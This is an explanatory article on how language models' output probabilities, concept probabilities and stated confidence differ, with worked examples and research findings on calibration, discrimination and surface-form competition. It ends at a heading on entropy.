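# Language model confidence: output probabilities, stated probabilities, and why the stated ones vary

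## How a model produces an answer, and what can be called its confidence

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on huge collections of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on models of this kind. People who rely on a chatbot's answers would like to know how sure the model is of each one. They can try to infer this from the probabilities the model computes at every step of its writing, or they can ask the model, which will usually reply with something like "I'm 90% sure". The two numbers may differ, and the model may give a different percentage when asked the same question again. Whether either number can be called "confidence" depends on what it is the probability of.

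### From prompt to answer

Models read and write tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word, or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed list of them called its vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary size at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

Given a prompt, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-service model with four possible next tokens, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request. Their logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which softmax converts to probabilities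 of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

Before applying softmax, one can divide all the scores by a number T, the temperature:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and a temperature above 1 flattens it. In the toy model, the leading token has probability 0.869 at T = 0.5, 0.637 at T = 1 and 0.453 at T = 2, although the network and its scores are the same in all three cases. Anyone who treats these probabilities as confidence therefore has to state the temperature. The usual choice is T = 1, which leaves the model's own distribution unchanged, and all the figures below assume it.

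The program then picks a token, either by taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). With sampling, the toy model would escalate the case about one time in five. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the question "Who directed Fight Club?" as an example. The first draw may give "David", and with "David" now part of the input, the next may give "Fincher". The loop ends when the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

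The probability that the model writes one exact sequence of tokens, the *string probability*, is the product of the probabilities along the way. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Such products shrink quickly as answers get longer. Keeling and Street calculate that a sequence of fifty words, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 0.000014. A low string probability may therefore mean only that the answer is long. To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often take the n-th root of the product, where n is the number of tokens (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). This gives a kind of average probability per token (0.8 in the fifty-word example), though the result is no longer the probability of anything the model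 might write.

### The capital of Australia

Take an invented case, figures included. Someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model has just six possible answers, with these string probabilities:

| Wording | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| The city's name alone | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| "It's …" | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| "The capital is …" | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The product rule is easy to follow if we pretend that every word is a single token. The model opens with "It's" with probability 0.22, and after "It's" it continues with "Canberra" with probability 0.77. The probability of "It's Canberra" is the product of the two, about 0.17. The 0.22 measures how likely the model is to open with that wording, not how likely it is to name a particular city.

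What such numbers mean depends on how developers trained the model. Training starts with *pre-training*, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that the network predicts the next token of existing text as well as it can. The result is a *base model*. For a base model, the 0.28 can be read fairly directly as an estimate of how often text that begins like this prompt continues with "Canberra" and then stops.

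Most people never use a base model. Developers turn it into an assistant through *post-training*. Türkoğlu (2026) describes the usual steps in *Large Language Models*. The model first trains on instructions paired with good answers. Then people rank answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and its predictions serve as rewards for further training. Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that each reward goes to a single answer, never to a distribution over answers, so the model gets the most reward by putting all its probability on whichever answer scores best. In practice, developers add a penalty that keeps the model from moving too far from its pre-trained distribution. After post-training, the 0.28 no longer estimates how often anything occurs in text, and it is much less clear what it does estimate.

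*Chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, also makes the answer's probability harder to interpret. Users can elicit this reasoning by putting worked examples in the prompt, and developers can train a model to produce it by rewarding correct final answers. In both cases, the probability of the answer depends on the particular reasoning that the model wrote first. If that reasoning ends with "so the capital must be Canberra", the word "Canberra" in the answer line will have a probability close to 1, whatever its probability was before the reasoning. Calculating the probability of "Canberra" given the question alone would require summing over all the chains of reasoning that might have preceded it.

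### Four quantities

The example separates four things that people call "how sure the model is" or "how likely the answer is to be right".

The string probability of "Canberra" is 0.28. That is the chance that the model writes this one word and nothing else.

The *concept probability* of Canberra is 0.60, the chance that the model names Canberra in any wording. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines concept probability as the summed probability of all the strings that some rule assigns to the same answer. The most probable single string here is "Sydney", which greedy decoding would write every time, even though three out of five sampled answers name Canberra.

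Suppose the user then asks "How sure are you?" and the model writes "90%". This is its *stated confidence*, as a phrase such as "fairly sure" would be. No step in the arithmetic ties the 90% to the 0.28 or the 0.60. The model produces "90%" one token at a time, by the same loop that produced the city. The string "90%" has its own string probability, perhaps 0.4, and "95%" and "80%" account for most of the remaining probability.

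The last quantity is the actual chance that the answer is right. For a single settled question, this is either 0 or 1. For the capital of Australia, it is 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney". A chance between 0 and 1 requires a group of questions. Suppose the model's leading answer has a concept probability of 0.60 on each of a thousand questions, and 750 of those answers turn out to be right. The chance for answers of that kind is then 0.75. This figure depends on the questions as well as the model, so a thousand questions about capitals might well give a different figure from a thousand about the birthdays of minor officials.

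These quantities differ in how easily a user can observe them. Only some companies publish token probabilities for their models. Without them, a user can still estimate the concept probability by asking the question a hundred times and counting how often each answer comes back. A user can get the stated confidence by asking the model for it. Measuring the chance of being right requires an answer key, which a person with a real question doesn't have, and this is why they want one of the other three as a stand-in.

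An *event probability*, the chance that something happens in the world, is different from all of these. If rain falls on 70% of days like tomorrow, a model that must name tomorrow's weather will be right most often if it always writes "rain". The answer then has a probability of 1, while the event probability of rain is still 0.7. Wagner and Abend make the same point with a biased coin. A forecaster who wants to be right as often as possible calls the likelier side on every toss, so the frequency of the calls doesn't show how biased the coin is. A model can therefore be right to give an answer a high probability even when the event itself is uncertain.

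### Two ways for a confidence score to be good

Any of the numbers above can serve as a score attached to an answer, and researchers judge such scores on two separate properties.

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A confidence score is calibrated if 70% of the answers given a score of 0.7 are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

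*Discrimination* is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the simplest case of calibration without discrimination: a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 0.6 to everything. Suppose such a model answers ten questions, six of them correctly, and compare the constant score with two others:

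| Score | On the six right answers | On the four wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.6 each | 0.6 each | 0 | 0.5 |
| Inflated | 0.99 each | 0.95 each | 0.39 | 1 |
| Two-level | four at 0.8, two at 0.4 | one at 0.8, three at 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 |

The constant score matches the accuracy of the batch as a whole but is useless for deciding which answers to double-check. The inflated score works well for that, since a cut-off at 0.97 catches every error, but every answer it scores at 0.95 is wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that raising all of a model's confidences by the same amount leaves its AUROC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same. The two-level score is perfectly calibrated but still mixes right and wrong answers at both levels.

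The calibration errors in the table treat each distinct score as its own bin. If 0.99 and 0.95 are put in one bin, the inflated score's error drops slightly, to 0.37, although the model is the same. Partly for this reason, many researchers also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better. The Brier score needs no bins and depends on both properties. It is 0.24 for the constant score, 0.36 for the inflated one and 0.20 for the two-level one.

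### Where confidence might lie

There are four views on which number, if any, to call the model's confidence. The first uses the token probabilities, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call the only confidence signal that exists by construction, since the others have to be elicited or interpreted. The second, which Nakkiran and colleagues develop, uses the distribution over meanings, so the model in the example is 60% confident of Canberra however it words the answer. Wagner and Abend prefer the model's own explicit report, because a written probability is at least about the event, whereas a token probability is about what to write. The fourth view is that there may be no single quantity to find. Keeling and Street leave this possibility open when they call it plausible but unproven that models have *credences*, the philosophers' word for degrees of belief in a proposition.

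## The view that confidence lies in the token probabilities

Of the four candidates, the token probabilities have the best claim to be accurate by design. At every position in a text, pre-training penalises the network by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose 70% of the texts that begin in a certain way continue with "A" and the other 30% with "B". If the model gives "A" a probability of p and "B" the rest, its average penalty is

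−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The average loss is smallest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61. It rises to 0.76 at p = 0.9 and to 0.69 at p = 0.5. The same holds for any set of frequencies, so a base model does best by matching its probabilities to how often each token comes next. If training scored only whether the model's most likely token came next, the model could put 0.51 or 0.99 on "A" and do equally well.

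This argument about predicting text also applies to answering correctly when the correct answer is what comes next in the text, as in an exam paper printed with its key. If "A" follows 70% of the questions of some kind because A is the correct choice in 70% of them, then 0.7 is accurate both as a forecast of the text and as the probability that A is correct. How close real networks come to this ideal is an empirical question.

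### Lettered choices

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using four base models from the AI company Anthropic with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of the network). Each prompt gave a question, a list of options labelled (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the word "Answer:". The researchers read off the probability of each letter. The questions came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks; MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects; and three smaller sets.

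Kadavath and colleagues checked the probabilities of all the options, including the wrong ones, and found the largest models well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and improved further when the prompt included five solved examples. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, they saw no clear link between accuracy and calibration, so a model could do badly at a task and still assign probabilities that reflected its low accuracy.

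Calibration depended a good deal on the layout of the question. With lettered options, each answer is a single token, so the model can't divide its probability among several wordings. Calibration was worse in BIG-Bench's default layout, which has no letters and requires the model to write out the option it picks.

Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt performance more, sharply reducing both accuracy and calibration. The 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, even after twenty solved examples. Kadavath and colleagues point out that an ordinary multiple-choice question only requires comparing the listed options. A probability of 0.8 on (B) may therefore mean only that (B) looks much better than (A) and (C), not that (B) is probably true.

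### P(True)

The same researchers used a True/False format to have the model judge one answer at a time. The prompt gives a question and a proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the label for "True". On BIG-Bench questions, each paired with either the right option or a randomly chosen wrong one, the largest model's P(True) was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

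This format also works for open questions, because the model can supply the proposed answer itself. Kadavath and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1 to trivia questions, arithmetic, passages with a missing word, maths word problems and programming tasks. They then put each answer into the True/False prompt and measured P(True). This is still a token probability, but the token is a verdict on the answer rather than part of it. A model might write "James Monroe" one time in five when asked who the third US president was, yet give "True" a probability of only 0.05 when asked whether that answer is true.

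Models had difficulty assessing their own answers. Models of all sizes could more easily sort answers from smaller models into right and wrong. With a fixed, general-purpose prompt, the largest model's P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated. For instance, nearly all its arithmetic answers got more than 0.5.

Putting twenty solved examples from the same task in the prompt improved calibration more than it improved the ranking. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them improved results on the short-answer tasks, but helped less on code and word problems. Using both gave the best Brier score on every task. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right substantially more often than answers in general, and the gap grew with model size.

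These results are good evidence that a token probability can carry information about whether an answer is correct. They are less useful to someone with a single question, who seldom has twenty solved examples of the same kind.

### Scoring a longer answer

Most answers run to more than one token, and then someone has to decide how to combine the probabilities. Suppose a user asks who was president when the United States bought Alaska, and the model may write "Andrew Johnson" (correct) or "Ulysses S. Grant" (wrong). The figures are invented, and each word counts as one token:

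| | Andrew Johnson | Ulysses S. Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.60, 0.75 | 0.38, 0.98, 0.99 |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Average per token (n-th root of the product) | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| First token only | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Johnson has the higher product of token probabilities, but Grant has the higher average. Once the model has written "Ulysses", the next two words are easy to predict, and they raise Grant's average without making him more likely to be the right answer. Length normalisation removes the penalty for long answers, but it favours answers with predictable parts.

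The first-token score has a different weakness, because different answers can share a first token. "Andrew" also begins "Andrew Jackson", which accounts for the other 0.15 of its 0.60. If the model were evenly split between Johnson and Jackson after "Andrew", the product for Johnson would drop to 0.30, below Grant's 0.37, but the first-token score would still be 0.60.

Researchers still have reasons to average. Kadavath and colleagues tried using the average penalty per token to tell right answers from wrong ones, with some success. They chose the average over the sum because harder programming problems need longer solutions, so a summed score would partly measure length.

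Researchers still average token log-probabilities over much longer texts. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports a confidence figure for each of several benchmark environments, calculated by averaging the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the model's messages there, except special control tokens. That average includes connecting words, formatting and restatements of the task. It measures how predictable the model's prose was, which may or may not correspond to how likely its conclusions were to be right.

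### A probability of text is not a probability of the world

All of these scores start from the probability that the model writes a particular text. The main objection to the view is that this is the wrong kind of quantity to measure confidence, however one combines the token probabilities.

Suppose a model is asked for the chance that a fair die lands on 4. If it can answer correctly, it will write "1/6" with a probability close to 1. If it is instead asked to roll the die, it should write each of the six numbers with a probability of 1/6. The chance of a 4 is the same in both cases, and the model may be equally accurate about it in both. Someone who reads the token probability from the first case as the chance of a 4 gets a figure close to 1 instead of 1/6.

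Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, tried the second kind of request on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and on DeepSeek-Chat, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They wrote ten prompts, such as flipping a coin or picking a card, and told the models to respond only with the result. Each prompt also had a version that asked for a fair or random choice in so many words. They drew five samples per version and averaged the probability of the output. Four of the ten scenarios show the pattern:

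| Scenario | Chance of one outcome | GPT-4.1, plain / explicit | DeepSeek-Chat, plain / explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 1.0 / 0.999 | 1.0 / 0.998 |
| Die roll | 0.167 | 0.96 / 0.924 | 0.3 / 0.593 |
| Playing card | 0.019 | 0.4 / 0.13 | 0.6 / 0.994 |
| Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66 / 0.2 | 0.979 / 0.4 |

Every answer was valid, but neither model came close to matching a fair coin or die. Both wrote "heads" in all ten coin flips and "4" in all ten die rolls. Explicitly asking for randomness often helped a little, but it made DeepSeek-Chat more likely to pick one particular face of the die and one card, the seven of hearts.

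Five samples would be too few to estimate these probabilities by counting, but Toney-Wails and Wails read them directly from the companies' interfaces, so the small number matters less. One pair of DeepSeek-Chat results looks odd. If the model really gave "4" a probability of 0.3 in the plain version, all five samples would be 4 only about once in 400 tries. The GPT-4.1 figures don't have this problem.

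The prompt "roll a fair six-sided die" can be read as a request to guess a roll or to imitate a die, though imitation is the more natural reading. Answering "4" every time is as good as any other guessing strategy, since it is right one time in six, but it fails as an imitation. On either reading, 0.96 is not the model's estimate of the chance of a 4. In follow-up chats, Toney-Wails and Wails found that both models could describe the correct distributions when these came up, though the paper gives only examples and no counts.

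Earlier work by Lovering and colleagues used stories that give the odds. In one, Billy reaches blindly into a bag of 17 red and 99 blue marbles, and the model has to fill in the colour he grabs. There too, the token probabilities of several model families did not match the odds in the text.

### Which distribution should a model have?

Wagner and Abend, whose paper was accepted as a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trace such mismatches to a conflict between goals. They distinguish a completion distribution (how people continue a text), a response distribution (which reply is best) and an event distribution (what happens in the world). Replacing their biased coin with a loaded die, which lands on 4 half the time and on every other face one time in ten, lets us add the request for an imitation:

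| What the prompt asks for | Ideal probabilities |
|---|---|
| Continue a text that mentions a throw | Each face as often as such texts name it |
| Guess the next throw | "4": 1 |
| Imitate a throw | "4": 0.5, every other face: 0.1 |
| State the chance of a 4 | "50%": 1 |

The target of pre-training is the completion distribution, which differs from the event distribution because people don't report everything they see faithfully and in proportion. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

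Post-training makes the distribution of responses the target. Instruction training still uses the −ln p penalty, but applies it to a selected set of helpful replies. The rewards used afterwards favour a single best reply, which is "4" when the model is asked to guess the roll of the loaded die.

Suppose 80% of texts that begin "The keys to the cabinet" continue with "are". A model continuing the text should give "are" a probability of 0.8, but a model asked to name the most likely next word should give it a probability near 1. Wagner and Abend point to research that treated such a gap as a defect of the model, but they argue that a perfect model would show it too.

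Researchers often find that a chatbot gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.95 but is right far less often, and they report this overconfidence as a failure of calibration. Wagner and Abend also call this a "category error", because they think a model that aims to be right should show this excess. They even count the overconfidence findings as evidence for their framework. That seems too generous, since a model that was bad at estimating its chances could show the same excess, so we can't use the finding to tell the two explanations apart.

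They propose having the model write the probability out, since "50%" is then the correct reply and the model loses nothing by giving it. The abstract on the conference website calls this "the only theoretically sound method". The milder May 2026 version of the paper makes an exception for a probability estimator that developers train separately, and it doesn't claim that current models are good at writing probabilities.

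Kadavath and colleagues had built an estimator of that kind. They added an extra output to the network and trained it to predict P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", which is the share of the model's sampled answers to a question that would be correct. After training on trivia, it reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on the passages with a missing word. A separate estimator avoids confusing uncertainty about the text with uncertainty about the world, but it has trouble with unfamiliar kinds of questions.

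### The defenders' reply

A defender of token probabilities can concede that they don't measure confidence when the model predicts a die roll, but maintain that they do when it answers a multiple-choice exam question. Exactly one of the listed answers is right, the uncertainty lies in the model's knowledge, and there is no chance process for the model to imitate. If the prompt looks like a test paper with the correct answers filled in, predicting the next letter is the same task as estimating which letter is correct.

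Wagner and Abend's framework allows for this. They show that the probability of a text equals the probability of the event it describes when the writer has seen the outcome and always reports it faithfully, as the writer of an answer key does. They nevertheless list Kadavath and colleagues among the researchers who mistake output probabilities for confidence, and they summarise that group's general finding as poor calibration. But Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration when base models chose among lettered options.

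The reply is much weaker once a model has been turned into an assistant. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration of one such model by raising the temperature to 2.5, but restricting a model to fixed answers does not guarantee that its probabilities are reliable. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) tested the assistant model Qwen3-32B on sorting texts into fixed categories, using the probability of the category label as its confidence. Across four datasets, the average AUROC was 0.623, modestly better than chance, and the calibration error was 0.283. Random numbers had a lower calibration error, 0.223, although they were useless for ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct.

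The view holds up best when a base model answers a question with a known set of possible answers, each one token long. In other cases, a token probability may still help to rank answers, but reading it as the chance of being right requires testing it on questions whose correct answers are known.

### Who can see token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one with published weights) on their own hardware can see the probability of every token. For other models, access depends on the company's API, the interface through which programs send prompts and receive answers. APIs usually report these probabilities as *logprobs*, their natural logarithms, so a logprob of −0.105 corresponds to a probability of 0.90.

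Merdjanovska and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's Bedrock as examples of APIs that don't return logprobs. Two of the three authors work at Amazon, so they are well placed to know about Bedrock. The claim is too broad for OpenAI. In October 2026, *Create a model response*, the reference page for OpenAI's main API, still listed logprobs among the outputs a developer can request.

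The option doesn't work with every model. In a spring 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users compared test results. GPT-5.1 returned the chosen token's logprob and up to five candidates. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also returned the chosen token's logprob, but one user got a server error from both when requesting two or more candidates. Another user later got twenty candidates from GPT-5.4 and an error from its smaller version. For the original GPT-5 models, the thread quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

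This suggests that access to token probabilities depends on whether a developer can switch off the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI lets developers do this for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the old restriction still applies, outside developers cannot get the token probabilities of OpenAI's flagship model.

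## One answer, many wordings

A user who asks for a capital city rarely cares whether the reply starts with "It's". The string probability depends on such details, because the total probability of an answer is split among all its acceptable wordings. In the Australia example, the most likely single string is "Sydney", at 0.32. "Canberra" on its own has only 0.28, but the three Canberra wordings add up to 0.60.

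Suppose a new version of the model also uses a fourth wording, "Canberra, ACT" (the territory in which the city lies), but names Canberra exactly as often as before. If the fourth wording has a probability of 0.12, the other three must shrink to make room for it:

| Wording | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.28 | 0.224 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.17 | 0.136 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.15 | 0.120 |
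| "Canberra, ACT" | 0 | 0.120 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Anyone who treated the string probability as the model's confidence would conclude that the new version is less sure of Canberra. Length normalisation doesn't help, because it corrects for the number of tokens in a string, not for the number of other strings that give the same answer. The probability of a single string is only a lower bound on the concept probability, which is the combined probability of all the wordings of that answer.

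### Surface form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this effect its name. A surface form is an exact wording, such as "computer" or "PC". If either word would correctly answer a multiple-choice question but only "computer" is listed, any probability the model gives to "PC" is not counted toward the correct option.

Their main example comes from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. It asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may well favour "bathtub", which isn't on the list, and leave little probability for the rarer phrase "whirlpool bath". A wrong option with a common name can then get a higher probability than the right one. Similarly, when asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3, an OpenAI model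 from 2020, correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "U.S. of A." a lower one.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing each option's probability by its probability in a neutral context, which contains the general form of the task but not the question:

score(y) = p(y | question) / p(y | neutral context)

The logarithm of this ratio is called domain conditional pointwise mutual information. It measures how much more likely the question makes the option, so an option is no longer scored lower just because its wording is unusual.

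One of their cases starts with "The bar closed because" and offers two continuations. The neutral context is the word "because" alone. With invented probabilities, in chances per million, the calculation goes like this:

| | "it was crowded" | "it was 3am" |
|---|---|---|
| After "The bar closed because" | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| After "because" | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Ratio | 2 | 50 |

The crowd has the higher raw probability, but the hour, which is the better explanation, has the higher ratio. The ranking reversed in the same way with GPT-3's actual probabilities.

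Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 16 test sets from 13 datasets, using four sizes of GPT-3 and four of its predecessor, GPT-2. The corrected score was the most accurate, or tied for most accurate, on 62% to 87% of the test sets, depending on the model. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. But on the easier part of ARC, a collection of school science questions, the same model's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. They suspect that many correct answers there are stock phrases, so their high probability in a neutral context was a useful clue.

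To test whether competition between wordings had caused the low scores, the researchers reversed the questions in COPA, the dataset with the bar example. They gave the model "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so" and compared the probability of "the bar closed" after each. Both versions score the same string, so different wordings of the answer don't compete. In the original question, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" had lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20, a factor of roughly 55 in natural logarithms. In the reversed question, the log-probability of "the bar closed" was about −12 for both times.

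Holtzman and colleagues concluded that competition was the main cause of the depressed accuracy, but their figures support this only weakly. Averaged over the eight models, the option with the highest raw probability was correct 71.9% of the time on the original questions and 72.7% on the reversed ones, while the correction raised accuracy on the originals to 74.8%. For the largest GPT-3, reversing the questions lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden part of the benefit of reversing them, but the correction could also help for some reason other than competition.

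### When competition cannot change the answer

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can matter at all. They add up the probabilities of the listed options and call whatever is left over the probability on other strings. If every bit of this remainder belonged to synonyms of the runner-up, would the runner-up overtake the leader? It can't if

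1 − (sum over the listed options) < p(leader) − p(runner-up)

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remainder is 0.10, so "puddle" could reach at most 0.45, which is still below 0.55. The Australia example fails the test because "Sydney" has 0.32 and "Canberra" 0.28, a lead of 0.04, while the remainder is 0.40. Other Canberra wordings account for 0.32 of that remainder, enough to reverse the order. Failing the test shows that competition could have changed the choice, not that it did.

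The researchers applied the test to six models on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, with one solved example in each prompt. When the prompt left out the options, the test ruled out competition for at most 12% of the questions. Listing the options with letters and scoring only the letters raised that share to between 55% and 100%, depending on the model and dataset.

If competition had been holding accuracy down, removing it should have raised accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, where guessing gets 20% of the questions right, the results for three of the models were:

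| Model | Probability on the options: not shown / lettered | Accuracy: not shown / lettered |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B (base model) | 1.6% / 97.3% | 57.4% / 18.4% |
| GPT-3 davinci (base model) | 4.6% / 98.5% | 63.5% / 48.3% |
| text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | 13.6% / 99.95% | 71.4% / 79.4% |

Nearly all the probability moved onto the listed options in every case, but accuracy rose only for the post-trained model. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that the neutral-context correction always helped when the prompt left out the options, but often hurt the strongest models when the prompt included them. On MMLU with lettered options, for instance, the correction cut text-davinci-003's accuracy from 65.3% to 52.9%.

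The original diagnosis is right that, as a matter of arithmetic, a string's probability leaves out the other wordings of the same answer. These results make it much less certain that this omission explains the low test scores, or that the correction works by repairing it. Wiegreffe and colleagues' experiment can't rule out that explanation, because adding lettered options changes the task as well as removing the competition between wordings. OPT 30B's accuracy of 18.4% suggests that it couldn't use the letters, whether or not it could answer the questions without them.

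Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, avoided this problem by training models that differed only in the wording of their training texts. One model with a billion parameters learned from English documents, and another learned from the same kind of documents after a language model had translated them into Spanish and back into English. Under standard scoring, the first model led by 2.3 percentage points on the easier part of ARC. The researchers then wrote up to five paraphrases of every option and scored each option by its most probable wording, which reduced the lead to 0.1 points. Most of the original gap therefore came from the models' familiarity with the phrasing of the options rather than from a difference in knowledge.

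They also reworded only the correct options, which raised accuracy by about 8 points for a model of this size. They take this to mean that many apparent errors are mismatches of wording. But picking the best of several wordings favours whichever option is reworded. When every option was reworded this way, the first model's accuracy on these questions fell slightly, from 72.3% to 70.4%. Wording can clearly distort a comparison between models, but the 8-point gain exaggerates how much knowledge it conceals.

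### The definition of concept probability

Neither remedy gives the probability that the model will name a particular answer. The neutral-context score measures how much a question changes an option's probability, and it can be far above 1, as the 50 in the bar example shows. Scoring by the best wording tests whether the model has learned the answer in some form, which is what Janeiro and colleagues wanted to find out. In the Australia example, this method would still choose "Sydney", since 0.32 is the highest probability of any single string, and Canberra would be chosen only if the probabilities of its wordings were added up.

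Nakkiran and colleagues define the sum in general terms. A *collapsing function*, B, takes a question x and a string y and assigns the string to one of a finite number of classes. The concept probability of class k is then

P(k | x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over every string y for which B(x, y) = k

In the Australia example, B puts the three Canberra wordings in one class, with a total probability of 0.60. On this view, the model's answer is the class with the highest total, and its confidence is that total.

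B must take the question as an input because two strings can be equivalent answers to one question and different answers to another. For example, "It was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" give the same reason for a bar's closing but different closing times.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026), a paper on comparing models across languages, points out that paraphrases often differ slightly in meaning and carry different amounts of information, so there is no theoretical reason for a model to give them similar probabilities. "Canberra, ACT", for example, tells the user a little more than "Canberra". This is not a problem for concept probability as long as B groups strings that give the same answer, even if they are not exact synonyms. But someone has to decide what counts as the same answer. If any B were allowed, it could group replies by their first letter, and the totals would be valid probabilities but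 irrelevant to the question. A concept probability is therefore always relative to a choice of B, and how researchers match meanings in practice can change the number.

### Why researchers sample instead of adding

The invented model had six possible answers. A real model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write 50,000²⁰ sequences of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴. Most are gibberish with a negligible probability, but nobody can list all the sensible ones.

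The formula for string probability doesn't provide a general shortcut, either. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text of a fixed length ends in the word "love". Because each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, the exact calculation has to cover roughly every sequence that could lead up to that word.

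Even a single wording can have several probabilities to add up, because a model can divide the same text into tokens in different ways. It might write "Canberra" as one token, or as "Can" followed by "berra", and the reader would see no difference. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that adding up the probabilities of all the ways to divide a text is #P-hard. That makes it at least as hard, in general, as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle, a task with no known efficient method.

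Sampling avoids the sum by drawing n answers to the same question, applying B to each and counting how many land in each class. A wording nobody anticipated still counts if the model writes it. The method also works with chain of thought, since each draw includes its own reasoning and only the final answer is counted. The draws must be independent and at temperature 1. Near temperature 0, the Australia model would write "Sydney" every time, and Canberra's count would be zero.

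The price is random error. If the true concept probability is p, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For Canberra, with p = 0.60, this gives:

| Number of samples | Standard error | Chance that fewer than half name Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 17% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 6% |

If an answer's true probability is 0.6, an estimate from ten samples will fall between 0.5 and 0.7 about two times in three. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 samples per question. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples, so reducing it to 0.01 would take 2,400. A rare answer, with a probability of 0.01, has about a 60% chance of not appearing in 50 samples.

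Picking the leading answer after seeing the samples, then reporting its share, also biases the estimate upward. If a model is evenly split between two cities, one of them will usually be ahead by luck in ten draws, and the leader's share will average 0.62 instead of 0.50. With 50 draws, the average is still 0.56. A small sample can therefore make a model look more confident than it is. Whether answers with a concept probability of 0.60 are right 60% of the time is a separate question.

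## Entropy over strings and entropy over meanings

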